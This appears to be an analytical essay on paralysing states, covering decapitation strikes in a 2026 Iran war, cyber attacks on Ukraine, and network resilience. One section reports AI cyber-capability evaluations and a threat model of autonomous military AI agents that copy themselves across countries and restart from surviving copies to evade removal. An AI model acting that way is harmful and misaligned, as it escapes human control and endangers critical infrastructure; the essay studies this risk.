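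President Trump said that day that he wanted regime change, and he and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, called on Iranians to overthrow their government. Iranian security forces had killed thousands of protesters in January, so there was some reason to hope for an uprising. *What is behind the strategy to take out Iran's leadership?*, an analysis from the first days of the war, describes the attackers as seeking to paralyse Iran. By April the White House was giving reporters a different list of aims, which covered Iran's missiles, navy, allied armed groups and nuclear programme.

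Iran's leaders neglected an obvious precaution by meeting in one place, but the attackers did not rely on luck. Israeli officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that they had recruited insiders and broken into street cameras and payment systems across Iran. By 30 March, the Israeli military had counted more than 250 senior officials killed since Khamenei's death. The campaign was a remarkable success on the first test, given that American aircraft attacked Iraq's leaders fifty times in 2003 without killing any of them.

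### Firing without orders

Within hours, Iran launched missiles and drones at Israel, at American bases around the Gulf, and at cities in the region. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* that Iran hit radars, satellite communications and important aircraft at bases in five Gulf states. Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil, almost stopped.

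Some of this came from preparation. In 2005 Mohammad Ali Jafari, who later commanded the Guards, introduced a scheme he called mosaic defence. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a force of semi-autonomous regional units that can keep fighting when they lose touch with higher command. During the first week, The National (2026) quoted Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, as saying that Iran had spent two decades studying American defeats in the countries to its east and west, and that bombing the capital did not affect its ability to fight.

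The best evidence that units were acting alone is Araghchi's own admission. On the second day Iranian weapons hit Oman, which had been mediating between Iran and the United States. Araghchi said this "was not our choice" and that isolated units were following general instructions they had received in advance, according to Arab Times' *Iran’s military units are acting independently* (2026). He had a motive to disown an attack on a friendly country, but his account is believable because a government that wants to look in control does not lightly admit that it cannot reach its own troops.

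If the account of pre-delegation is true, the instructions let crews retaliate when nobody could give them orders, as Iran intended, but also made the crews hard to call off. This kind of retaliation needs very little coordination. A crew with a launcher and the position of an airbase can fire when it likes, whereas a counter-attack by several divisions needs a working headquarters. Like Iraq in 1991, Iran had chosen a way of fighting that a damaged command system could manage.

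### Who took over

Iran had told officials to name several successors and keep the names secret. An interim council ran the country for a week, and on 8 March the clerics of the Assembly of Experts made Khamenei's son Mojtaba supreme leader. The strike that killed his father had wounded him. In *Tehran is a Different Beast Now*, Bucy (2026), a former CIA analyst, still did not know in October where Mojtaba was or what condition he was in.

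For some weeks American and Israeli intelligence thought Iran's real leader was Ali Larijani, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council. Israel killed him on 17 March, and Iran appointed a successor. By September Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of the Guards, held the post. The Cipher Brief describes the elected president as a figurehead and reports that the civilian side of the state had lost much of its power as the Guards took control.

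The killings changed who ran Iran and probably caused real confusion in the first days. Stoil (2026), a historian at the US Army War College who tested Warden's five rings against the war, accepts that they may have caused "temporary paralysis". But the government chose a leader in nine days, kept its security forces loyal and went on fighting for more than five weeks, so the attackers failed the second test.

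Stoil thinks Warden's order of targets is wrong for a state like Iran, where loyal security forces in every town keep the population down. He would start with the outermost ring and attack the police, the Guards and the Basij, a volunteer militia, until people no longer feared them. The attackers had already begun this. The Institute for the Study of War (2026) lists strikes on a border regiment, a Guards ground unit and a Tehran police station in the first two days, and Israel later killed the head of the Basij. No uprising followed. Stoil could answer that they did far too little of it, but he doesn't estimate how much would be enough, and a country of nearly 90 million people would have a very large number of such targets.

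### Missiles, ships and the strait

Iran's armed forces suffered heavily. On 1 April a White House official claimed that Iran's navy was "combat ineffective", that its drone attacks had fallen by 90 per cent and that two-thirds of its production facilities were damaged or destroyed (Axios, *Trump's blurry vision of victory in Iran*, 2026). An American submarine had sunk an Iranian frigate near Sri Lanka. By 24 March Israel had made more than 600 strikes on missile sites, and its military said that some crews were refusing to go to their launchers. Israeli raids in 2024 and 2025 had already weakened Iran's air defences, and on 4 March an Israeli F-35 shot down an Iranian jet over Tehran.

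Nearly all these figures come from the attackers. A fall in launches may also mean that a country is saving its weapons, and Iran evidently had plenty left. The head of the Gulf Cooperation Council said in November that Iran had fired over 7,000 missiles and drones at the council's member states during the war.

Iran's navy shows the difference between the first two tests. The Americans sank or disabled most of it, partly to keep the Strait of Hormuz open. But Iran could still close the strait with mines, drones and missiles fired from the shore, so the loss of its warships made little difference to shipowners. The Guards said two more tankers hit mines there on 29 November.

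### From ceasefire to stalemate

A two-week ceasefire began on 8 April. Talks in Islamabad failed a few days later, and the United States blockaded Iran's ports. Trump then extended the ceasefire indefinitely, and in June the two governments signed a memorandum to end the war. Under the draft that officials read to reporters, Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions but not permanently lift them, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026).

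Before the end of June an Iranian projectile hit a cargo ship in the strait, and several days of strikes and counterstrikes followed before both sides agreed to stop, according to Reuters' *Iran, US Agree to Halt Attacks and Renew Talks, US Official Says* (2026). The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July after more Iranian attacks on merchant ships, and the memorandum expired in August. Trump chose the blockade over more bombing. On 20 November CBS News reported that the United States and Israel were considering a new offensive. As of 1 December, Qatar was still passing messages between the two sides, and The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) described a months-long impasse.

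| American aim | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Change the regime | The Islamic Republic survives, and the Guards dominate it |
| Destroy the missile force | Badly damaged, but still a threat to the Gulf states |
| Destroy the navy | Mostly achieved, though the strait is still dangerous |
| Eliminate Iran's allied armed groups | Hezbollah went back to war with Israel in March, and the Houthis in Yemen attacked Saudi Arabia in October |
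| Prevent an Iranian nuclear weapon | Iran still has its enriched uranium and refuses to admit inspectors during the war |

The nuclear aim matters most because Trump and Vice-President JD Vance now use it to justify the war. Western officials quoted in Khaleej Times' *Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026) said much of the uranium was probably deep inside a mountain near Natanz. Another official, a European briefed by his country's intelligence agency, said the campaign had "achieved the opposite of what was intended".

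Trump nevertheless claimed a radical change of regime in November, saying he had now dealt with three Iranian leaderships in succession, according to *ترامب نحو إبرام اتفاق دائم مع إيران*, a report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. By that definition, the aim was met on the first morning, but this isn't the change he asked Iranians to bring about in February.

### Pape's warning

Pape had argued against decapitation since the 1991 war with Iraq, and he repeated the argument as soon as Khamenei died. In *Killing an enemy leader often escalates conflict and chaos*, he compares Iran with Chechnya, which was fighting for independence from Russia in the 1990s. In April 1996 Russian aircraft traced the satellite phone signal of the Chechen president, Dzhokhar Dudayev, and killed him with missiles. The war went on, and power moved towards commanders who were more willing to escalate, such as Shamil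 Basayev.

Pape argues that when a foreign attack kills a leader, it makes him a martyr, so the successor has to prove his resolve and anyone who suggests compromise looks disloyal. He thinks the danger is greatest when the strike works perfectly, because the attackers then believe they control what comes next.

Dudayev's death did not end the Chechen resistance, and Russia withdrew within months, after Chechen fighters retook the capital. But the militants gained the upper hand only later. Dudayev's successor went to Moscow to sign a ceasefire in May 1996, and in January 1997 Chechens elected Aslan Maskhadov, who had negotiated the peace, over Basayev.

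Iran has followed Pape's pattern more closely. US intelligence concluded after about two weeks that the regime would probably survive, weaker but more hard-line, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Iranian Regime Consolidating, Cracking Down*. Bucy thinks the killings removed Khamenei's caution and left officers who assume they will be killed anyway and see little point in being careful. Alan Eyre, a former American diplomat, said of Iran's politicians that "everyone is scared of being the softest hardliner". He said the speaker of parliament had suffered politically for his part in the interim agreement.

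That agreement does show that Mojtaba Khamenei's government could sign one. It is also hard to know how much of the hardening came from the killing of leaders, because Iran was under heavy bombing by enemies who had announced that they wanted to overthrow its government, and that alone might have put the Guards in charge.

### Wearing a government down

Austin Long, a former Pentagon planner now at MIT, is also sceptical about decapitation. He says in an interview relayed in Fakti.bg's *Beheading the Iranian regime* that his research found it ineffective against structured organisations, because they can always promote someone. Jenna Jordan, who studied many attacks on militant groups, similarly found that old, large and bureaucratic groups survive best. *The war in Iran* (O'Neill, 2026) compares her findings with those of Patrick Johnston, who was more optimistic about decapitation but still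 found that it helped only under certain conditions.

Long points out that nearly all this research concerns insurgents and terrorists, who only need to survive. A state has to collect taxes and keep order, which may become steadily harder if someone keeps killing its leaders. He thought the fifth successor to the supreme leader might decide to negotiate. Egypt Independent mentions the possibility that deputies will refuse promotion to jobs likely to get them killed.

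The war did not properly test whether killing leaders paralyses a state. The most intense killing lasted less than six weeks, and Iran filled the vacancies throughout. There are some signs of strain, since the new supreme leader stays out of public view and officials disagree in public. But political analysts told Reuters in November that nobody in Iran was in a position to agree a deal. If they are right, the attackers have damaged the part of the state that could have given them what they wanted, and more killing would probably damage it further.

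One could also count the military damage as a success in itself. The legal scholar Schmitt (2026) concludes in *Strategic Attack on Iran* that air power was essential in the war but insufficient to win it, and an Iran with fewer missiles and factories is less dangerous until it rebuilds them. This is a fair defence of the bombing, but it describes ordinary destruction of forces, not paralysis. The forces that survived were enough to deter further attack. Trump held off from renewed bombing partly because the Gulf states feared Iranian strikes on their oil and gas plants.

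The campaign was supposed to be short, but the fighting killed thousands of people and, by the Pentagon's estimate, had cost the United States $48 billion by November. Trump's party lost control of Congress that month, and Vance blamed the war, according to JNS's *Trump wants ‘real deal’ with Tehran that is ‘acceptable to me’* (2026).

### The seizure of Maduro

Eight weeks before the attack on Iran, the United States removed another hostile leader with much better results. On 3 January 2026, American special forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas and flew him to New York to face drug charges. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over, and most of his government stayed in place. *Why Decapitation Doesn't Necessarily Defeat a Regime* (Yeganeh, 2026) reports that she has put up only token resistance to American demands.

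Venezuela therefore passes the first and third tests but fails the second, since its ministries, courts and army kept working. The Americans got their way because the state was not paralysed and someone could still agree to their terms and make officials carry them out. Trump had also publicly threatened her with a worse fate than Maduro's if she refused.

The Americans also asked less of Rodríguez, who could keep her job and her life by cooperating, whereas Iran's leaders heard on the first day that their government had to go. In *Striking the Top Without Invading*, Alrababah and Di Lonardo contrast the operation in Venezuela with the one in Iran, where they could not tell whether Washington wanted to weaken the regime, bring it down or merely destabilise the country. Long noted that the attackers had nobody in Tehran to put in charge. Unlike Venezuela, Iran could also hit back at the world's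 oil supply.

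## Has a cyber attack ever paralysed a country?

The United States and Israel could reach hostile leaders because they had commandos and aircraft close enough. Hackers can attack a country's computers from the other side of the world without risking a pilot, so a cyber attack looks like an easier way to paralyse an enemy. People have predicted paralysing cyber attacks for more than thirty years, and in that time hackers have attacked the banks, power grids and phone networks of several countries.

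### The predictions

In *Cyberwar Is Coming!*, written for RAND soon after the 1991 war with Iraq, Arquilla and Ronfeldt (1993) predicted that future wars would be decided by which side knew more and could keep its enemy uninformed, rather than by mass or mobility. They began with a scenario in which small, mobile forces compel a large, dug-in army to surrender "with little loss of life on either side". Fuller hoped for a similar result in Plan 1919, but through faster tanks rather than better information. By cyberwar, Arquilla and Ronfeldt meant disrupting or destroying an army's information and communications by any means, so bombing a telephone exchange would count.

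Winn Schwartau, a writer on computer security, warned the US Congress in 1991 of an "electronic Pearl Harbor". In 2012 Leon Panetta, then the American defence secretary, said a "cyber Pearl Harbor" would "paralyze and shock the nation". Pearl Harbor is an odd example of paralysis, since the United States declared war the next day and went on to win.

### The record

People who discuss whether hackers could stop a country usually cite the same few attacks, listed below. Nobody has proved who organised the first, on Estonia. Western governments or Ukraine attribute the rest to Russian military intelligence, but Russia denies it.

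| Attack | Reach | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, April–May 2007 | Websites of the government, banks and newspapers | On and off for about three weeks |
| Ukrainian power grid, December 2015 | About 230,000 people | Six hours |
| Ukrainian power grid, December 2016 | Part of Kyiv | 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | About 500,000 computers in Ukraine, and organisations in 65 countries | Days or weeks, with much data lost for good |
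| Viasat, February 2022 | Tens of thousands of satellite modems across Europe | Weeks for some customers |
| Kyivstar, December 2023 | About 24 million mobile customers | About eight days to full recovery |

The attacks on Estonia began after its government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn, a decision it did not reverse. Most Estonians already banked online, but the largest bank lost its online service for only an hour or two at a time. Some sites stayed open to Estonians by blocking visitors from abroad.

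Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) reconstructs the attacks on Ukraine up to 2017 from interviews, leaked documents and forensic reports. In 2015 hackers cut the power, and staff at the power companies restored it by switching to manual control. The blackout affected less than 1 per cent of the population, and no Ukrainian outlet put it on its front page. A year later the hackers came back with software that could in theory have damaged equipment, but they made a mistake and it didn't. Engineers who had learned from the first attack restored the power before most people woke up.

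NotPetya, a program that destroyed data and spread by itself, did far more damage. The Danish shipping company Maersk spent ten days reinstalling about 45,000 computers. Maschmeyer puts the cost to Ukraine at about 0.5 per cent of that year's economic output, or roughly two days' work. NotPetya also hit Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. Two months later, Ukraine's association agreement with the European Union, which Russia had tried hard to prevent, came fully into force.

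Hackers disabled the modems of Viasat, an American satellite company, about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, at first spoke of a huge loss of communications, but later explained that the army had relied mainly on landlines. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, considered it plausible but unconfirmed that the attack worsened communications at the front. He thought Russian cyber attacks might have contributed modestly to the invasion and had done negligible damage since, while radio jamming gave the Russians an advantage around Kyiv.

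The attack on Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, was the most successful on the first two tests. The hackers destroyed much of the company's internal network and stopped its operations for days. Customers lost phone service and mobile internet, and air-raid sirens failed in some places. But the attack did not paralyse the country. People bought SIM cards from rival operators, and the army, which had other means of communication, kept fighting.

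A criminal gang arguably disrupted a government more than any of these attacks did. In April 2022 it locked Costa Rica's finance ministry out of its systems and demanded a ransom. The attack badly disrupted tax and customs services for weeks, and the new president declared a national emergency. The government refused to pay, and the rest of the state kept working.

There is less public evidence about the wars of 2026. Cyber attacks helped cut most Iranians off from the internet on the first day of the Iran war, but Iran's government often shuts down the internet itself, and its missile crews could fire without it. Israeli hackers probably contributed more by breaking into the street cameras that helped locate Iran's leaders. President Trump suggested that American expertise had turned off the lights in Caracas during the raid that captured Maduro, but he did not say whether that meant hacking.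 If it did, the hackers needed only a short blackout, because the raid lasted just a few hours.

### Why the damage was small or brief

The political scientist Thomas Rid argued in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* that an act of war has to be violent, force the enemy to do something and serve a political purpose. He classed cyber attacks as sabotage, espionage or subversion because he knew of none that met all three conditions. This conclusion depends partly on his definition of war, and an attack that stopped a country for a month without hurting anyone would still satisfy Fadok's definition of paralysis.

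Erik Gartzke's more important objection is that an attacker gains little from damage the victim can repair unless someone exploits the disruption, usually with an army. Hackers also have trouble making threats. A general can parade his tanks and still use them, but a hacker who proves that he can get into a power company prompts the company to look for him.

Jon Lindsay studied Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel reportedly used to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran replaced about a thousand centrifuges and kept enriching uranium. Lindsay concluded that the attack caused only a modest delay, even though it required the resources of powerful states.

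Maschmeyer offers a more general explanation. Hackers usually depend on secretly exploiting weaknesses in systems that other people designed, and a victim who discovers them can shut them out. He argues that this forces them to trade off three things:

- speed, the time from starting an operation to producing its effects
- intensity, which combines how severe the effects are with how many targets they reach
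- control over the target systems and over what happens to them

Hackers in a hurry learn less about the target, so they make more mistakes. Those who want a bigger effect have to get into more systems, or more sensitive ones, which makes them more likely to be noticed. Working carefully avoids both problems but can take years. Maschmeyer thinks an attacker can maximise at most two of speed, effect and control over the operation, and only by giving up much of the third.

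His evidence is five Russian operations against Ukraine. In 2014 hackers spent two or three months preparing an attack on the election commission, but they overlooked its backups, and staff restored the system before polling day. The 2015 blackout took 19 months to prepare and the 2016 blackout took 31. NotPetya took only six months and had an enormous effect, but its makers could not control where it spread. They spent twice as long on its successor, BadRabbit, which they did control, and it reached about 200 targets.

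The pattern fits Maschmeyer's theory, but the five operations are few and not independent of one another. The 31 months for the second blackout include the 19 spent on the first, and the hackers reused much of NotPetya's code in BadRabbit. Incompetence may also explain some of the failures. One Ukrainian expert told Maschmeyer that the hackers were "just people" who had "screwed it up".

If Maschmeyer is roughly right, paralysis is an especially difficult goal for hackers, because they would have to stop many important systems, choose when they stop, and keep them stopped. Repairs are an even bigger problem for hackers than for bombers. In 2015 the hackers disconnected about thirty substations, and engineers needed up to six hours to restore them. If each repair took six hours, keeping thirty out of action would have taken 120 successful attacks a day. The hackers could not have made these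 attacks remotely while the engineers were working the switches by hand.

### Cyber attacks and the fighting in Ukraine

A cyber attack might be too brief to stop a country but still help an army. In *Invisible Digital Front*, Kostyuk and Zhukov (2017) tested this with data from the war that began in eastern Ukraine in 2014. They collected 1,841 cyber attacks between August 2013 and February 2016 from news reports, hackers' announcements and a security company's records of internet traffic. They compared these with 26,289 physical operations by government and pro-Russian forces, and interviewed 14 participants and experts.

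Kostyuk and Zhukov examined what one side's forces did after the other side's hackers became more active. Those forces should have attacked less for a while if the hacking had worked as pressure, or more if it had provoked them. The two researchers found little or no effect in either direction. Hackers on both sides had trouble even reacting to events at the front, and each group seemed to work in isolation. Data from Syria's civil war, covering 682 cyber attacks and 9,282 acts of violence, gave a similar result.

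This is good evidence that everyday hacking did not change the fighting. It is weaker evidence about a rare, severe attack, since most of the 1,841 attacks were minor, such as overloading or defacing websites. Kostyuk and Zhukov looked only for short-term effects, so they would have missed slower ones. They compared the hackers of 2014 to the airmen of the First World War, whose armies had not yet learned how to use them.

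The later record in Ukraine is similar. According to Anticoruptie.md's *Cyber Aspects of the Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, the CyberPeace Institute had documented more than 650 pro-Russian cyber attacks by mid-2025, none with a decisive effect on the battlefield. Russian missiles and drones have caused far longer blackouts than Russian hackers.

### Are states saving their best attacks?

A sceptic can reply that this record shows only what states have chosen to use. Using secret access to an enemy's power grid usually means losing it, so a government would keep its best access for a major war. In 2024 US agencies said that Chinese state hackers had been inside some American critical infrastructure for at least five years, apparently to be able to disrupt it in a conflict. Russia also had a reason for restraint in February 2022, because it expected to need Ukraine's power stations itself.

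Maschmeyer doubted that the Ukrainian blackouts were tests for something bigger. He thought it unlikely that anyone would spend years on a weapon and then reveal it in a trial, and he pointed out that the hackers had not used the tools again. That second point is now out of date, because in April 2022 the same group tried a newer version of its 2016 software against a Ukrainian electricity company. Ukrainian officials said they had stopped the attack. The reuse weakens Maschmeyer's case against the testing theory, but the attack also shows that the hackers failed in the middle of a major war, even with six more years of experience.

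Healey (2022), a specialist in cyber conflict, objected that Maschmeyer ignored several key factors in concluding that cyber operations have limited usefulness. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that the trade-off applies in every setting, and that cyber operations tend to work less well the more important and urgent the goal is. However, a government that has already spent years getting into its enemy's systems can act at once when war begins. It has to stay hidden until then, though, and every year gives the victim another chance to find the intruders or replace the equipment.

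Nobody outside a few governments knows how much access to other countries' networks they hold in reserve, so a much worse attack than any so far remains possible. But such attacks are probably not easy. Russia has had strong reasons to use whatever would work in Ukraine since it began losing ground there in 2022, and its cyber attacks have not paralysed the country.

### What AI changes

AI could loosen Maschmeyer's trade-off if it did the slow, skilled part of the work. The hackers behind the 2015 blackout needed five months to get from the companies' office computers to the systems that controlled the electricity, and another fourteen months to learn how to use those systems.

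Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026), an early version of that model, made by the American company Anthropic, finished the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. It was the first model to finish, and it completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, against 16 for the next best model.

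The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a month later, a newer version of the same model finished the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, centred on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first simulation three times. Using a separate set of shorter tasks, the institute had estimated in February that the length of task a model could do reliably was doubling every 4.7 months. Both new models were well ahead of that trend, but the institute could not yet tell whether the pace had changed for good.

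These results are mostly evidence about speed. The simulated networks are small, the model starts with access to them, and nobody is defending them. They also lack the security software that companies often use, and a model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. Maschmeyer argues that the need to avoid discovery slows hackers and limits what they can attempt, so by his account the simulations leave out the main constraint on attackers. The AI Security Institute acknowledged that its results do not show how well models would do against real, defended systems, and said it was building simulations with active defenders.

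Others have also questioned how much these models change. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on many tests without causing the same alarm. It adds that a successor, Claude Mythos 5, was only modestly better on cyber benchmarks. This gives reason to doubt that one company had made a unique leap, but it also means that more than one company could build such a model.

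Some delays are organisational rather than technical. An article on War on the Rocks argues that US Cyber Command takes weeks or months over operations that could help in a crisis within hours because it inherited the patient habits of an intelligence agency. The article proposes, in part, letting lower-ranking people decide. Faster software would not help a commander who still has to wait for permission, but giving the software permission in advance would, with some loss of control.

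### Weapons that copy themselves

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, worry about states giving such permission to AI agents that plan and carry out cyber operations without human direction. They expect states to aim these agents at electricity, fuel and water supplies, because threatening to cut these off is a powerful way to pressure another country. A small state without nuclear weapons might also want an agent that retaliates by itself if an enemy kills the government or cuts it off from the internet. This is pre-delegation, which led Iranian units to attack Oman against their government's wishes. Dubber and Lazar think competition will push states to use the agents before anyone has tested them properly.

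They argue that such a weapon would be much harder to stop than a rogue drone, which eventually runs out of fuel. An agent could copy itself to computers in many countries, or spread its parts among them, and restart from any surviving copy, so defenders would have to find every one.

Dubber and Lazar admitted there was no public evidence that anyone had used a fully autonomous agent of this kind. They wrote that existing tools could already do most of the separate jobs, but were weakest at deciding without human help what to do after gaining access. Running a large model across scattered, unreliable machines would also be slow. They regarded these as engineering problems that well-funded states could solve within a few years, and the institute's later results support them on the planning of long attacks.

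They also answer three objections. The first is that AI agents are too fragile. They reply that computer networks follow fixed rules and are easier for software to interpret than a battlefield, and that two self-spreading programs, NotPetya and WannaCry, did more than $14 billion of damage without any ability to adapt. The second is that such large programs could not hide. They answer that companies have repeatedly failed to notice thieves copying hundreds of gigabytes of data. The third is that a treaty would work, which they doubt because cyber weapons are cheap, deniable and hard for inspectors to verify.

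NotPetya is a mixed example for Dubber and Lazar. It shows that software can spread around the world out of anyone's control, but it cost Ukraine only about two days of output. An agent that could not be removed would be worse mainly because it could attack again, as the Allied bombers did at Leuna. Ukrainian companies could close an opening once the Russian hackers had used it, but an agent that kept finding new ones might undo repairs as fast as engineers made them. Dubber and Lazar do not estimate how many systems would have to fail, or for how long, before a country stopped working.

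They recommend manual controls and paper records that work without a network. Ukraine's engineers restored the power in 2015 by operating Soviet-era equipment by hand. A utility that has replaced such equipment, or no longer employs people who know how to work it, would probably take longer to recover.

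## What makes a state or an army hard to paralyse?

In 1991 Iraq's government fell back on couriers, and in 2015 Ukraine's engineers switched the power back on by hand. Both could still work without the equipment they normally relied on. Engineers at RAND began to measure this kind of resilience in the early 1960s, when the US Air Force wanted communications that would still carry orders after a Soviet nuclear attack.

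### Baran's networks

Paul Baran, who led this work, compared three network layouts in *On Distributed Communications* (1964). In a centralised network, every station connects to one switching centre. In a decentralised network, such as the American long-distance telephone system of the time, stations connect to local centres and the local centres connect to one another. In a distributed network, each station connects to several neighbours and there is no centre.

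Baran simulated attacks on a distributed network of 324 stations in an 18-by-18 grid. He gave every station the same chance of destruction, then counted the stations in the largest group of survivors that were still connected to each other. He treated smaller groups as useless because he wanted to know how many stations could still work together as a whole. Theorists of paralysis want to prevent roughly this kind of cooperation in an opponent.

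He measured redundancy as the ratio of links to stations. At a ratio of one, a network has just enough links to connect every station, and losing a few stations in the middle splits it. At a ratio of about three, the network survived very heavy attacks, losing almost nothing beyond the stations the weapons destroyed, and adding more links helped little. Each network held up until the attack reached a certain strength and then broke up quickly.

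Extra links only helped if the stations could use them flexibly. Baran also simulated a network in which each pair of stations had three separate routes, fixed in advance. It lost contact much sooner than a network whose stations could look for any surviving route after the attack. Stations that could do this were barely affected when each link was out of action half the time.

The grid also raised the number of weapons an attacker needed. Baran estimated that cutting a network in two across a line of 32 links would take 288 weapons, or nine per link, if each had an even chance of destroying its target and the attacker wanted to be 90 per cent sure of success.

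### A star and a random network

Suppose an organisation has 101 offices and sends every message through one of them, the hub. If an attacker destroys ten offices at random, there is about a 90 per cent chance that the hub survives and the remaining offices can carry on. An attacker who knows which office is the hub can stop every message by destroying that office alone.

Suppose 10,000 offices are connected at random, with four links each on average. In *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, Cohen, Erez and colleagues worked out when networks like this fall apart. The network holds together only if an office reached by following a link has, on average, at least one other link. Otherwise, most chains of connections soon reach a dead end and the network breaks into fragments. In a random network, this happens when the surviving offices average one link each.

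Suppose the offices in a network have four links each on average. If an attacker destroys half of them at random, the survivors keep about two links each. If the attacker destroys three-quarters, the survivors average one link and the network breaks up. This critical loss is 1 − 1/k, where k is the original average number of links, so a network that averages ten links breaks up when it loses 90 per cent of its offices.

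The network gets much weaker before it reaches that point. The table uses Baran's measure, the size of the largest group that can still communicate.

| Offices destroyed at random | Average links per survivor | Survivors in the largest group | Share of the original offices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 98% | 98% |
| 25% | 3 | 94% | 71% |
| 50% | 2 | 80% | 40% |
| 70% | 1.2 | 31% | 9% |
| 75% | 1 | Almost none | Almost none |

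With 70 per cent of its offices gone, the network has technically not broken up, but fewer than one in ten of the original offices can still reach the main group.

Real cables mostly run between neighbouring stations, which makes a network easier to break up because many of a station's links lead to places it could already reach through its neighbours. Physicists have calculated that a square grid, in which each station links to its four nearest neighbours, breaks up after losing about 41 per cent of its stations at random.

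### Networks with hubs

Many real networks fall between the star and the random network, with a few very well-connected nodes and many minor ones. In 2000, *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, by Albert, Jeong and Barabási, compared a network of this kind, which it called scale-free, with a random one, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. When 5 per cent of the scale-free network's nodes failed at random, the average path between the remaining nodes did not lengthen, because nearly all the failures were minor nodes. Removing the best-connected 5 per cent instead doubled the average path, and removing about 18 per cent broke the network into small pieces.

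"Error and Attack Tolerance of Complex Networks" reports that a map of the internet with 6,209 nodes fell apart when the best-connected 3 per cent were removed. It concludes that hubs protect a network against accidents but leave it very exposed to an informed enemy.

Some of their results should be treated with caution. They reported that the random network broke up after losing 28 per cent of its nodes, even when the losses were random. Cohen and colleagues' formula gives 75 per cent for the same number of links, and it agrees with a long-established result in mathematics. Magnien, Latapy and Guillaume reviewed the theory and ran many more simulations in *Impact of Random Failures and Attacks on Poisson and Power-Law Random Networks*. They accepted the basic findings but considered them "much less striking than generally thought". Counting nodes also makes attacks on hubs look more efficient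 than they are, since destroying a hub with 100 links removes as many connections as destroying 25 ordinary nodes with four links each.

Knowing where to strike makes a large difference. Barabási's textbook *Network Science* estimates that a power grid would break up after losing 61 per cent of its nodes at random, but after losing only 20 per cent if the attacker started with the best-connected ones. In a country with 1,000 large substations, that would mean 200 targets. A modern air force could hit that many, but the hackers who blacked out part of Ukraine in 2015 reached about thirty.

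### Where the internet keeps its busiest machines

Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (*The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, 2005) objected that the real internet has no such hubs at its centre. A router, the machine that passes data between links, can handle only so much data per second, so it can serve either many slow links or a few fast ones. Engineers put the routers with many links at the edge, where they collect traffic from customers, and join a few fast routers in the middle with long, expensive cables. If a well-connected router at the edge fails, its customers lose service but few others are affected.

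Doyle and colleagues illustrated this with two small model networks whose routers had the same numbers of links, arranged differently. The network with hubs in the middle could carry less than a hundredth as much traffic as the one built on engineering principles, and it collapsed when the hubs failed. Even after heavy damage, the engineered network carried more traffic than the other did intact. They designed both models to make their point, so the size of the gap means little. But the comparison shows that an attacker can't find the critical nodes just by counting links.

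The two groups also studied the internet at different scales. Doyle and colleagues looked at individual machines, while each node on Albert and colleagues' map was a whole network, such as an internet provider's, which no single bomb can remove.

Doyle and colleagues thought the internet's real weakness was parts that keep working but misbehave. It copes very well when parts disappear, because traffic finds a way around them. Worms and viruses spread by hijacking the mechanisms that make the internet adaptable. NotPetya spread this way through networks that were working normally.

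### Repair, substitution and cascades

In these models, a destroyed node is never repaired, so the attacker never has to strike it again. The surviving nodes also cannot form new links, whereas people cut off from one network usually try another, as Kyivstar's customers did when they bought SIM cards from rival operators. Olson's argument that people find substitutes for essential goods applies to communication too.

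Simple models of connection also leave out the way one failure can cause others, which helps the attacker. When a power line fails, the current moves to other lines and may overload them. On 14 August 2003 a software bug disabled the alarms in an Ohio control room, so the operators did not know that they had to redistribute power after an overloaded line touched a tree. According to *Network Science*, the failure spread until 265 power plants had shut down and about 55 million people in the United States and Canada had no electricity. This happened without anyone destroying a fifth of the grid, but most people had their power back within about two days because most of the plants had shut down automatically for safety and were undamaged.

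Baran's measure has a further limit when the nodes are people, because a brigade that has lost contact with the others may still know what to do, whereas an isolated telephone exchange is useless.

### Armies that expect to lose contact

Helmuth von Moltke, who led the Prussian general staff from 1857 to 1888, commanded armies too large and too spread out for one person to direct. Instructions issued under him in 1869 told commanders not to order anything that subordinates could decide for themselves. The German army developed this into *Auftragstaktik*, the ancestor of mission command, which the American and British armies took up in the 1980s.

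The historian Martin van Creveld explains in *Command in War* (1985) that commanders never have all the information they want. An army can respond by gathering and processing more information, or by organising itself so that its parts need less. Gathering more makes the army depend on its headquarters and radios, which an enemy can attack. An army whose units need little information gives the enemy much less to disrupt.

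Mission command can let subordinates spoil their commander's plan, as Moltke discovered. In August 1870 he planned to trap a French army near the river Saar. General Karl von Steinmetz moved his troops across the path of a neighbouring German army, and a divisional commander started a battle at Spicheren before the other forces were in place. The Germans won the battle, but the French escaped the trap. Mission command also needs well-trained officers whom the government trusts. Saddam could not use it because he feared a coup more than an invasion.

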